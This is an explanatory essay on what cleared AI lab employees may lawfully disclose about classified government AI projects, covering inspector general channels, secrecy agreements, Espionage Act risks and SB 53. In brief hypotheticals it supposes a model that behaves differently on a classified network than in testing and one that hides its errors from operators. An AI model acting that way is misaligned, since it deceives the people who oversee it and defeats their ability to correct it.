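# What AI lab employees may lawfully disclose about classified projects: intelligence whistleblower channels and AI whistleblower laws compared

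## Background: when telling someone a secret is lawful

Suppose an engineer at an AI company with a security clearance comes to believe that a classified project they work on for a US government agency is dangerous. Perhaps the model behaves differently on the secret network than it did in the company's own tests, or the agency has switched off a safeguard. Two bodies of US law are relevant if the engineer wants to tell someone who can act on the concern. The older one governs government secrets. Under it, complaints go to inspectors general (officials who investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies) and to the House and Senate committees that oversee US intelligence agencies. The newer one protects people who warn about dangerous AI. Its main example is California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, and members of Congress have proposed a federal counterpart, the AI Whistleblower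 Protection Act. Legislators had ordinary commercial AI in mind when they drafted these newer texts, which fit classified work badly.

Much of the confusion comes from conflating authorization with protection. Authorization is about whether a particular recipient may lawfully have a particular piece of information, while protection is about whether the employer may punish the engineer for the report. Different laws govern the two, and having one does not guarantee the other.

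Suppose the engineer describes the fault to a colleague at the next desk who holds the same clearance and works on the same program. The disclosure is lawful because the colleague is an authorized recipient, meaning someone who may lawfully have that information. But whistleblower laws usually protect only disclosures to the recipients they list, and a colleague of equal rank is rarely on the list. Most American employers may dismiss staff for any reason that no law forbids, so the engineer can be fired for this conversation even though it was lawful.

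California's SB 53 forbids AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general. An investigator in that office will not normally hold a federal clearance or have an official reason to see the engineer's classified test results. If the engineer sends them there, the ban on retaliation may well apply as written, but the engineer may still have committed a federal crime, because a state legislature cannot grant access to federal secrets.

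A complaint to the right inspector general, over a secure line, can meet both requirements. Revealing classified details in a newspaper interview is unauthorized, however good the cause. If the disclosure contains nothing classified, the authorization problem mostly goes away, so it matters a great deal what counts as classified.

### What makes information classified

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets out the system federal agencies use to classify information. Information becomes classified only if four conditions hold. An official with written authority to classify must make the decision. The information must be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. Its subject must fall within one of eight listed categories. And the official must judge that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage.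 The expected damage sets the level: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.

Most military uses of a language model would fit at least one of the classification categories. These include weapons systems, intelligence methods, cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that matter to national security.

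Ownership is the condition for classification that matters most to an AI company. If a lab trains a commercial model with its own money, tests it on its own servers and finds that it can help break into power stations, the result is alarming but not classified, because the government neither owns nor controls it and nobody produced it for the government. The lab can still call the result a trade secret, but trade secrets fall under contract and commercial law, which carry different penalties. If the same lab runs the same test under a Pentagon contract, an official may classify the result.

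Some cases fall in between. A contractor who produces information that seems to need classifying cannot classify it. Under the order, the contractor must protect the information as if it were classified and promptly send it to the agency concerned, which has 30 days to decide. Research that a lab does for itself is harder to judge when it touches on national security, because its status depends on whether the government can be said to control it.

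Nuclear weapons are the main exception. As the government reads it, the Atomic Energy Act restricts data on weapon design from the moment anyone creates it, and Obama's order does not affect the act. A lab that tests whether its model can design a warhead could therefore hold secret data that no official ever marked as secret.

Anyone who paraphrases or restates classified information in a new document has to carry the classification over, so the engineer's own memo about the danger is classified to the extent that it draws on classified material, even if it isn't marked. Officials may also classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that meets the standard for classification. An engineer who writes a warning using only unclassified facts therefore takes less risk than one who quotes a secret report, but still takes some.

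The order prohibits officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to avoid embarrassment. They also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. These limits mostly don't permit whistleblowers to disclose improperly classified information themselves. Instead, any authorized holder of the information may formally challenge its classification within the agency, provided they act in good faith. Agencies must protect challengers from retribution, offer review by an impartial official or panel, and tell them of their right to appeal to an interagency panel. Nobody may treat the information as public while a challenge is pending. The order also creates no right that a person could enforce against the government in court. An engineer who discloses information on their own judgment that it was improperly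 classified bears the whole risk if that judgment is wrong.

### Clearance, compartments and need to know

A person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. The finding of eligibility is commonly called a security clearance.

Newcomers tend to underrate the need-to-know requirement. A Top Secret clearance does not give its holder access to every Top Secret file. Obama's order defines need to know as a determination "within the executive branch" that the recipient requires the information for a lawful and authorized governmental function. The engineer cannot make that determination by deciding that a trusted friend with a clearance ought to hear about the project. Two cleared employees of the same lab, one working on logistics and the other on targeting, may not be legally entitled to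 know about each other's work. The same may be true of the lab's chief executive, who might have no clearance at all.

Some classified information has access restrictions beyond those normal for its level of secrecy. Intelligence agencies keep material about their sources and methods in compartments, and the Pentagon and a few other departments run special access programs. A person needs separate approval for each compartment or program. Only a handful of senior officials may create a special access program, and unless a statute requires one, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules are not enough. They must also keep the number of people with access reasonably small. For the most sensitive programs, an agency head may admit only the director of the office that oversees the whole classification system, and none of the director's staff. Nearly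 everyone the engineer may lawfully tell about such a program either works on it or supervises it.

When there is an imminent threat to life, or when the defense of the homeland requires it, the order allows an agency head or someone the agency head has designated to release classified information to people who would not otherwise qualify. An engineer who is certain that a system is about to kill people can only ask for such a release.

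### The criminal law

Breaking the executive order is not in itself a crime. Its sanctions are administrative: reprimand, suspension without pay, removal, and loss of access to classified information. These are serious for an engineer whose career depends on a clearance. They apply to contractors as well as government employees, and negligence is enough to trigger them.

Prison terms for disclosing secrets come from acts of Congress, chiefly the Espionage Act of 1917, whose main provision on leaks is now 18 U.S.C. 793. Under subsection (d), a person who lawfully holds documents or information "relating to the national defense" commits a felony by willfully passing them to anyone "not entitled to receive" them. Subsection (e) applies the same rule to people who hold such material without authorization. If the charge concerns information itself, such as something said in a conversation, prosecutors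 must also show that the speaker had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Each count carries a maximum of ten years in prison.

The word "classified" appears in neither subsection, and Congress never defined who is "entitled" to receive the information. In *United States v. Morison* (1988), a federal appeals court used the classification rules to define it. As a result, the clearance and need-to-know rules of an executive order largely determine whether a listener was entitled to the information, and telling someone who wasn't can lead to a prison term.

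A second statute, 18 U.S.C. 798, covers only classified information about codes, cryptographic systems and the interception of communications. This includes much of the work of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government systems. The statute is stricter because prosecutors need not show that the speaker had reason to expect harm, only that the person knowingly and willfully published the information or gave it to an unauthorized person. The maximum sentence is again ten years. An exception allows a person to give the information to a congressional committee "upon lawful demand", but it does not obviously cover an engineer who approaches a committee without being asked.

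Neither statute contains a public-interest defense, so a defendant cannot win acquittal by proving that the danger was real, that the public deserved to know or that the program broke the law. Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, sent satellite photographs of a Soviet shipyard to a British defense magazine. He argued that Congress meant the law for spies, not for people who talk to the press, but the court disagreed. Reality Winner's case is closer to that of an AI lab employee, because she worked for a private contractor at an NSA facility. In 2017 she mailed a news outlet one classified report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. She pleaded guilty under section 793 and was sentenced to five years and three months. Motive can still influence which charges a prosecutor brings or what sentence a judge imposes.

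Defenders of this strictness point out that one employee sees only a small part of a program and cannot know what a disclosure will give away, and that a system with so many clearance holders could not last if each of them decided for themselves what served the public interest. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes the official channels work. An employee who has no legal defense for going outside those channels depends entirely on them.

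### Inspectors general and cleared contractor employees

The inspector general is the most important of those channels. Congress created the modern system with the Inspector General Act of 1978, which gave major agencies an office that audits programs, investigates fraud and abuse, and reports to both Congress and the head of the agency. The Pentagon, the NSA and the CIA each have an inspector general, and since 2010 the intelligence community as a whole has had one too. According to *Making Lawful Disclosures*, a guidance page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the intelligence community's inspector general takes reports of fraud, waste or abuse from both government employees and contractors, and may investigate complaints of reprisal from either group.

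An inspector general can demand documents, interview officials and publish findings, but can only recommend, not order, that an agency shut down a program or retrain a model. The office is useful to the engineer because looking into an agency's classified work is a lawful governmental function, so a cleared investigator there can have a need to know. That investigator must also have access to the relevant compartment, and the information must be sent by approved means. Sending classified results from a personal email account breaks the rules even if they go to the right official. A sensible first contact contains no classified information and is only a request to speak with someone who has the right access, in a room approved for the discussion.

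Before a company's employees can have access to secrets, a government agency or a contractor that already has clearance must sponsor the company for a specific need. The Pentagon's security agency then examines the company's ownership, foreign ties and key managers before granting it a facility clearance. The contract sets out what is classified and how the company must guard it. The company next nominates employees, nearly all of them US citizens. They fill in a long questionnaire about their lives, government investigators check it, and government officials decide whether to clear them. Those who pass and sign the secrecy agreement become cleared contractor employees, who hold a federal clearance but work for a private company.

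Under this arrangement, engineers answer to both the government and their company. The government can take away an engineer's clearance. The company can't, but it can move the engineer to another project without dismissing them, which ends their need to know and their access to the first project. This is one reason reprisal, meaning punishment for a report that a law protects, is harder to spot in classified work than in an ordinary office.

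### Which AI companies do classified work

By late 2026 most of the leading American AI developers had classified business with the government, nearly all of it recent. Anthropic says it was the first frontier AI company to put models on the government's classified networks, and that it has supported the military since June 2024. A year later, in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the company announced a special set of models that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using. Anthropic did not name the agencies, and it limited access to people who work in classified environments.

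In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". Those prototypes became the basis of tools the military now runs on its classified networks. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, described more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

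OpenAI has disclosed more than most about the people involved. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense, the company announced a deal for classified use. It promised to send cleared engineers to help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". These employees might one day have something to report, and because OpenAI runs the models from the cloud and keeps control of its own safety systems, its staff may be well placed to notice when something goes wrong. An update of March 2, 2026 added that the department's intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use the service without a new agreement.

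On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon expanded the group of companies that will deploy AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is listed as an AI developer because it now includes xAI, as Senator Warren's office noted in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). The agreements cover two kinds of network. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes Impact Level 6 as for information up to Secret and Impact Level 7 as for highly restricted data. The agreements do not show how many of a company's own employees hold clearances, since a company could supply a model and leave most of the classified work to government staff.

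Anthropic is missing from the list because of its dispute with the Pentagon over mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) confirmed that the department had designated the company a supply chain risk, and argued that the designation applied only to the use of its Claude models as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Anthropic sued, but a federal appeals court ruled against it 2–1 on September 25, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring the company from Defense Department work.

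Yet Anthropic's intelligence work continued after the designation. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report from June that about six of the company's engineers were working inside the NSA, helping it use the Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. It was unclear whether they took part in live operations or only set the model up. That report relies on unnamed sources, as does *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), in which a US official described joint tests with intelligence agencies. Later in June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the NSA had lost the newest version of Mythos. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity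 alarm* (Associated Press, 2026) then reported that it had returned, with government approval, to a select group of US organizations, which the story does not name. The present state of Anthropic's work for the NSA is therefore uncertain, but what its engineers learned there remains as secret as before, whatever happens to the contract.

### Why the customer matters

Who buys from whom matters because different laws cover different classified contracts. Which law applies depends on whether the customer is an intelligence element, meaning an agency, or part of one, that belongs by law to the US intelligence community. Some parts of the Defense Department qualify, including the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence branches of the armed services, but others, such as an Army logistics command, do not.

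Two engineers with nearly identical jobs can have different legal protections when they report the same problem, such as a model that hides its errors from its operators. A cleared OpenAI employee who helps an ordinary military command use a model, under the agreement that excludes the intelligence agencies, can turn to a federal statute that forbids defense contractors to punish employees for certain reports. That statute has an exception for work done for intelligence elements, so an Anthropic engineer working inside the NSA, where the Financial Times reported that some were, has to rely on a separate and less complete set of rules. The intelligence office's guidance lists amendments to the National Security Act, a 2012 presidential directive known as PPD-19, and a procedure for taking an "urgent concern", the legal category for a serious intelligence problem, to Congress through an inspector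 general. For contractors, the guidance mainly describes protection of their security clearances, which is different from protection of their jobs.

The customer also affects which inspector general handles the case, which committees of Congress oversee the program and, if the work involves intercepted communications or codes, whether section 798 might apply to the disclosure. An engineer may not always know who the customer is. In May 2026 the Pentagon listed intelligence, warfighting and office work among the purposes of its AI program, so analysts in one part of the department may use a tool that another part bought. A cleared employee who wants to report a danger may first have to find out whose project it is, without asking anyone who lacks a need to know.

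## The secrecy agreements employees sign

Whichever agency is the customer, the engineer will have signed at least two secrecy agreements before starting work, one with the United States covering classified information and one with the lab covering its own confidential business information. Neither party can release the engineer from the agreement with the other. The lab cannot authorize the engineer to discuss a classified system, and an official who clears a document for release does not authorize disclosure of the lab's trade secrets in it.

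### Standard Form 312

Government employees and contractors sign the same secrecy agreement with the government, the Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement, usually called Standard Form 312 or SF 312. Signers promise never to divulge classified information unless they have "officially verified" that the government has authorized the recipient to have it, or they have written permission from the responsible agency. The promise covers speech as well as documents, and includes information still awaiting a classification decision.

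Anyone who signs the form must confirm that a recipient has the right clearance before disclosing classified information. An engineer must do this even if they reasonably believe that someone in an inspector general's office is cleared. A signer who is unsure whether something is classified must ask an authorized official before telling an outsider. Asking that question can reveal that the signer is thinking of reporting a problem.

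These obligations last for life, even if the signer leaves the lab or loses the clearance, unless the government releases the signer in writing. If the signer breaks the agreement, the agency can withdraw the clearance, and the Justice Department can ask a court to forbid a disclosure or to seize any earnings from one, because the signer assigned them to the government in advance. The form also lists the criminal statutes on secrets, which apply even to people who haven't signed it.

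SF 312 does not restrict ordinary unclassified information, so it does not stop the engineer from discussing the company's own tests of its commercial model.

### Prepublication review and the Snepp case

People who need access to compartmented intelligence also sign Form 4414, which imposes a duty that SF 312 does not. Before showing a piece of writing to anyone without the right access, they must submit it to the government for prepublication review if it contains such intelligence, describes related activities or may derive from them. The agency promises an answer within 30 working days and may demand cuts. An author who disagrees can appeal and eventually sue. A report to an inspector general's investigator who has the right access does not need this review, but an op-ed or a conference paper may.

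The NSA interprets the duty broadly. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026) quotes the agency's policy, which requires signers to submit everything they intend to publish and to report any unauthorized disclosure they learn of. Without approval, they may not even confirm or deny information about the NSA that is already public. An Anthropic engineer bound by that policy could not safely confirm the Financial Times report about the company's staff at the agency.

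The leading case on these agreements concerned *Decent Interval*, Frank Snepp's 1977 book about the chaotic American departure from Vietnam. Snepp, a CIA officer who had served in Saigon, had promised the agency that he would publish nothing about its activities without approval, but he never submitted the manuscript. The government sued him for breaking that promise and conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book contained nothing classified.

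In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court took all of Snepp's earnings from the book he had published without CIA review, and did so without hearing oral argument. The majority reasoned that Snepp had held a position of trust and that the CIA, rather than the author, had to judge what was safe to print. Skipping the review therefore harmed the government even if no secret got out. Proving the amount of that harm to a jury might have forced the CIA to reveal secrets, so the justices imposed a constructive trust, which treated the money as held for the government. Justice Stevens and two colleagues dissented, arguing that the CIA could not have blocked a book with no secrets in it, so Snepp's profits did not come from his failure to submit it for review.

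The rule also applies to people who worked for contractors. Edward Snowden, who last worked for the NSA through a private company, published a memoir in 2019 without submitting it for prepublication review. A federal court held that he had breached his agreements with the CIA and the NSA, and the resulting judgment exceeded $5 million.

Losing the proceeds may not do much to deter engineers who warn about a model, since few of them expect royalties. But the government can also ask a court to order them to submit future writing for review, and it can revoke their clearance. The delay from review may matter more, because thirty working days, though tolerable for a memoir, is a long time if an agency is about to deploy a system the engineer thinks is unsafe.

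The lab is under a similar restriction. Federal security rules for contractors bar a company from publicly releasing information about a classified contract, even unclassified information, without the review its contract requires. The lab therefore has a reason unrelated to its reputation to stop an employee's blog post about the contract.

### The company's confidentiality agreement

A lab's own agreement typically covers model weights, training methods, unpublished test results and business plans. Terms differ between companies, but the duty of secrecy commonly lasts as long as the information stays confidential, even after the employee leaves. The company can enforce the agreement by firing the employee, suing for damages or asking a court to forbid the disclosure. Breaking such a contract is not in itself a crime, though stealing trade secrets can be.

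Congress has limited what these contracts can restrict. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Since 2015, spending laws have barred agencies from funding contracts with companies whose confidentiality agreements stop employees from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to the designated federal investigators. Those spending laws expressly leave SF 312 and Form 4414 in force.

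Both limits help most when the engineer can point to lawbreaking, fraud or waste. A model can be dangerous without any of these, and that gap was central to a 2024 dispute at OpenAI. In May, according to Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), news broke that the company was pressing departing staff to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. The terms would have indefinitely barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce them.

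A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to give up nondisparagement agreements that cover risk-related concerns and to set up anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. A lab has the power to agree to these requests only for its own secrets, not the government's.

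Another lab wrote the same terms despite OpenAI's promise. Bullock and Arnold noted that courts might refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit could still deter people from speaking. California's SB 53 now forbids contracts that silence certain employees about catastrophic risks, and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make waivers of the rights it grants unenforceable.

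### The missing statement of rights

Government secrecy agreements are supposed to tell signers that they can still report wrongdoing. The requirement grew out of a dispute in the 1980s over SF 312's predecessor, which covered "classifiable" information. Critics feared that officials could use that word to punish people for revealing things nobody had classified. A. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force cost analyst known for exposing overruns, refused to sign, and Congress cut off money for enforcing such agreements. In 2012, Congress made the statement of rights a permanent legal requirement, at 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(13).

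Under the statement, the agreement does not override signers' existing rights and duties concerning classified information, communications with Congress, or other whistleblower protections. The same applies to reports to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles federal whistleblower cases. Those reports may concern lawbreaking, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A report about an unsafe AI system could fall under that last category. The statement creates no new rights, but agencies may not enforce an agreement that lacks it.

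The 2012 provision does not itself apply to the NSA, but the annual spending laws forbid using federal money to implement or enforce agreements without the wording. The NSA Office of the Inspector General found in August 2026 that the agency was violating this condition. The office had begun looking into the matter after an inquiry from Senator Chuck Grassley, a longtime advocate for whistleblowers, and had warned the NSA of possible violations. When it checked again, the agency had not made the necessary changes, so the office opened a formal evaluation.

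The NSA could not give investigators a list of all the secrecy agreements it had written because no single office was in charge of them. The investigators searched the agency's electronic files instead and found five. The main one, the Security Agreement that new employees sign, had some language about whistleblowers but not the current required text. The other four, which included forms for test proctors and advisory board members, did not mention whistleblower protections. Another five documents implied a duty of silence but were not labeled nondisclosure agreements, and they also lacked the required text.

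The compartment forms are more worrying for an AI lab. NSA staff usually gain access to a compartment by acknowledging an electronic briefing sheet, which serves as a secrecy agreement. Individual offices write these sheets from a common template, which lacked the statement. Two NSA specialists opened their own sheets during interviews and found it missing there too. Investigators concluded that people who acknowledge such a sheet may not realize they can still report wrongdoing.

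NSA employees take annual whistleblower training and also sign SF 312 and Form 4414, both of which carry the current wording, so the report does not show that staff were generally ignorant of their rights. An engineer would be unwise to treat a defective briefing sheet as permission to talk, because the other agreements and the criminal law still apply.

The NSA agreed to all three recommendations and said it would create a process for keeping the wording current, make its chief of staff responsible for compliance, and find and revise its existing agreements. The same lapse has occurred outside the intelligence agencies. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Anti-gag Clauses* found that the commission's agreements with federal employees broke the 2012 law.

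The NSA investigators did not review agreements written only for people who are not government employees, so their count does not cover the contractor-only forms a lab engineer might sign. The legal minimum for those forms is also lower. Congress lets agencies tailor secrecy agreements for outsiders involved in intelligence work, provided the form makes clear that it does not bar disclosures to Congress or authorized officials that are "essential to reporting a substantial violation of law". A lab engineer's contractor-only form therefore need not mention dangers that break no law, even if an NSA employee working on the same model is entitled to a form that mentions dangers to public safety.

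### A proposed agreement for the whole government

In May 2026, the Trump administration's Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for the federal workforce, proposed a new secrecy agreement for federal employees. OPM's *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026) would have let agencies have staff sign a promise covering "all non-public, confidential, or proprietary information", including unclassified papers about internal operations and decisions not yet made. The promise would have lasted for five years after an employee left, according to FedManager's *House Democrats Move to Block Federal Worker NDA Restrictions*, and signers would have had to tell their agency if they learned of other people's disclosures.

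OPM argued that the form only recorded duties employees already had and expressly preserved whistleblowing. Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit that opposed the plan, replied that employees would censor themselves rather than risk the penalties, which would weaken both inspectors general and congressional oversight. The penalties were becoming more serious. Government Executive's *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* reported that OPM had completed rules in July that let it remove workers who broke or refused to comply with a nondisclosure agreement, through a process that bypasses most of their appeal rights.

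OPM received about 30,000 comments, most of them hostile, and partly backed down in December. *Trump Admin Retreats From Plan to Require Federal Workers to Sign NDAs* (Walker, 2026) describes the new draft as a "certification" rather than an agreement. It covers only material that workers know to be protected by law, presidential order, agency rule or another enforceable policy. That is much narrower than all non-public material, although agencies can still write new rules and policies.

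Two House Democrats from Virginia, Eugene Vindman and Suhas Subramanyam, had responded to the original plan in August by introducing the Federal Worker Protection Act. Their bill would put a notice of whistleblower rights next to every signature line. The Office of Special Counsel would have to approve each agreement in advance and list it in a public register. An employee punished under an agreement for a protected disclosure could sue the agency directly in federal district court. According to Government Executive, such an employee must currently go first through an inspector general or the Special Counsel and then through an administrative board.

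The bill went to a House committee. It is unclear how well its approval system would work for intelligence agencies, because the Special Counsel has no jurisdiction over disclosures of foreign intelligence. Wagner (2026) reported in *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge* that two other Democrats introduced a simpler bill in November to deny OPM any money for its plan.

OPM wrote its May form for federal employees, so a lab's engineers would not have signed it. It could still have affected them, because the people best able to confirm an engineer's account are often the government staff who use the model every day, and the form would have given those staff another reason to keep quiet.

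### The Pentagon's waiver for UAP witnesses

The government can also loosen these agreements. On September 14, 2026, the Pentagon released people from parts of their secrecy agreements so that they could disclose what they knew about unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the official term for UFOs. *Pentagon offers new 'targeted legal relief' for UAP whistleblowers* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the waiver covers current and former civilian staff, service members and contractors who have or had access to national defense information about UAP. It overrides the civil and administrative penalties in their nondisclosure agreements and in the separate agreements for entering special access programs.

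People covered by the waiver may speak only to representatives of PURSUE, a project President Trump set up to gather the government's UAP records for possible release. The waiver does not let anyone talk to a journalist, and it does not by itself declassify anything. The Pentagon would not tell Vincent who the representatives were, which makes it harder for people who have promised to verify a recipient before speaking to keep that promise.

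The penalties the Pentagon listed are civil and administrative, although Vincent's article presents the waiver as protection from prosecution as well. The waiver probably protects against prosecution only indirectly. The Pentagon has now authorized a set of recipients, so they should count as entitled to the information under the Espionage Act. This reasoning is weaker for another agency's secrets, such as the CIA's, because the Pentagon may have no authority to share them.

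SF 312 already allows disclosures with written permission from the responsible agency. In principle, agencies could therefore, without a new law, let cleared lab employees take concerns about classified models to a named group of cleared AI specialists. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, is one possible host for the group. Engineers could then explain a technical fault to people equipped to reproduce it, without first having to prove that somebody broke a law.

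There are good reasons to doubt that it would work as well. The president wants the UAP records, but a report that a Pentagon AI system is unsafe may embarrass the officials who would have to grant the waiver and could later withdraw it. Collecting the information would also be more dangerous. Much UAP testimony concerns old events, while a file of AI safety reports would describe unrepaired weaknesses in systems the military is using, which would make it very valuable to foreign spies. Defenders of the current system can add that inspectors general already take such complaints and have the power to investigate them, so a second office might only confuse people about where to go.

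A waiver also gives the engineer little protection from the lab. The Pentagon can give up its own right to punish a breach, but the lab could still move the engineer off the project or enforce its own contract unless another law prevented it.

Congress has given UAP disclosures stronger protection than a waiver. The defense policy law for fiscal 2023 authorized disclosures to a Pentagon office that investigates UAP, provided they go through a secure reporting system. Those disclosures are exempt from secrecy agreements and do not violate the laws on classified information. The law also forbids reprisals by federal officials and contractors, including the loss of a clearance. A similar statute for AI would be harder to obtain than a waiver and would raise the same worry about collecting secrets in one place, but the department being criticized could not cancel it.

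## The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act: taking an urgent concern to Congress

The standard secrecy agreements preserve a signer's right to communicate with Congress, but they don't explain how to do so lawfully. For intelligence work, the main procedure comes from the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, which lets a person take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, and through that office to the House and Senate intelligence committees. According to *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a Congressional Research Service history, lawmakers wanted the act because they had left intelligence staff out of the main federal whistleblower law of 1989 and believed that the lack of any procedure had kept information from the committees.

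Three statutes now set out the procedure in mostly the same words. Section 416 of title 5 covers inspectors general across the intelligence agencies, 50 U.S.C. 3517 covers the CIA's, and 50 U.S.C. 3033 covers the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. Congress amended the procedure twice in 2022 and again in December 2024, so older guides to the Act are wrong on several points.

### Who may file, and where

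Contractors' employees can use the procedure on the same terms as government employees. An engineer whose lab works for the NSA can file with either the Pentagon's inspector general or the NSA's. The NSA's inspector general must forward the complaint to the Pentagon's within seven days. CIA contractors can file with the CIA's inspector general, and FBI contractors with the Justice Department's. Anyone working for an intelligence element can instead file with the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who works within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The director (DNI) oversees all 18 elements.

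Since December 2024 the Act has also expressly covered former employees, if the complaint concerns their time in the job, so an engineer who resigns over a project can still file a complaint about it.

Contractor employees cannot use the Act if their employer does not work for an intelligence element. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026), which covers October 2025 to March 2026, describes a complaint that a defense contractor had used Top Secret information to make supposedly unclassified products and sold them to foreign militaries. The inspector general did not decide whether the concern was urgent, because the complainant's employer did not work for an intelligence element. The office referred the matter to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies, but the complainant could not use the Act to reach the intelligence committees.

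A cleared OpenAI employee who helps an ordinary military command would probably get the same answer if the company had no intelligence contracts. The answer is less clear if a lab has a separate NSA contract. All its staff are then literally employees of "a contractor to the intelligence community", but an engineer on its Army project would still have to show that the problem concerned an intelligence activity.

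### From the inspector general to the committees

The complaint must be in writing. If the employee can't write one, for example because they have no suitable secure computer, the inspector general must help them write it or write down their oral account.

Congress also changed the law in 2024 to cover employees who learn of a danger from material they had no authority to see, such as a file from another compartment left open on a shared system. If an engineer reports such a danger to an intelligence inspector general by approved means, the report now counts as an authorized disclosure. According to the text in Lexaris' *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community*, the report does not violate any nondisclosure agreement, the rules under Obama's order, section 798 or any other law on unauthorized disclosure of national security information. The engineer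 still may not copy the file or take it home, because the rules on handling and removing secrets still apply.

The inspector general then has 14 days to decide whether the complaint "appears credible". Until 2024, this period began when the complaint arrived. It now begins when the employee confirms that they intend to report to Congress, so an engineer may be able to file first and give investigators time before the 14 days begin.

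The 14-day review period is very short for a technical complaint. The Intelligence Community Inspector General reported that the office has no direct technical access to most records outside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It often has to request them from units that may be close to the people under suspicion, or even led by them. In one recent case, the office ruled against a complainant and then received evidence that had not been available within the 14 days. An engineer can help by specifying which logs matter and which system holds them.

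After deciding whether a complaint appears credible, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who must forward it to the intelligence committees within seven days, with any comments. An agency head who sees a conflict of interest must return the complaint to the inspector general, who then sends it to the DNI and, for a Pentagon agency, the Secretary of Defense. The statute for the intelligence community's inspector general has no such step, even though complaints under it go to the DNI, who may be their subject.

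Officials and lawmakers disagree about whether a complaint that fails the credibility test must still go to Congress. The statute directs the inspector general to send the agency head notice and the complaint "upon making such a determination", and the agency head then forwards what arrives. "Such a determination" could mean any finding or only a finding that the complaint is credible. The drafting history supports the broader reading. According to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Inspector General for Agency*, the CIA statute originally required transmission only "if" the complaint appeared credible, and Congress replaced that wording in 2001. But the inspector general's published flow chart shows only credible complaints going to the DNI, and DeVine describes the step in the same way. The narrower reading also fits better with the next part of the Act, which gives the employee a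 separate way to reach Congress when the inspector general does not find the complaint credible. The employee would hardly need one if the complaint were going to Congress anyway.

An employee may contact either committee directly if the inspector general does not find the complaint credible or does not transmit it accurately. The employee must first send the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice that they intend to contact the committees. They must then obtain and follow the agency head's direction on how to do so "in accordance with appropriate security practices". The Act sets no deadline for giving that direction, and courts cannot review actions the inspector general or agency head takes under this procedure.

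The Act contains no provision allowing an employee to contact Congress directly when the inspector general finds a complaint credible and properly transmits it to the agency head, but the agency head does not forward it. An employee with a well-supported complaint can therefore have fewer options than one whose complaint the inspector general doubted.

Anyone who has filed a complaint may tell members or staff of the intelligence committees that they filed it and when. The provision does not cover the complaint's contents, but a committee that knows of the complaint can ask for it. The procedure gives no role to other committees, including the Armed Services committees that oversee most military AI.

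### What counts as an urgent concern

Most complaints about AI would have to fit the broadest part of the definition. It covers a "serious or flagrant" problem, deficiency, abuse or breach of a law or executive order, provided it concerns how the federal government funds, manages or carries out an "intelligence activity". The concern must also bear on national security, and a mere disagreement about public policy doesn't count.

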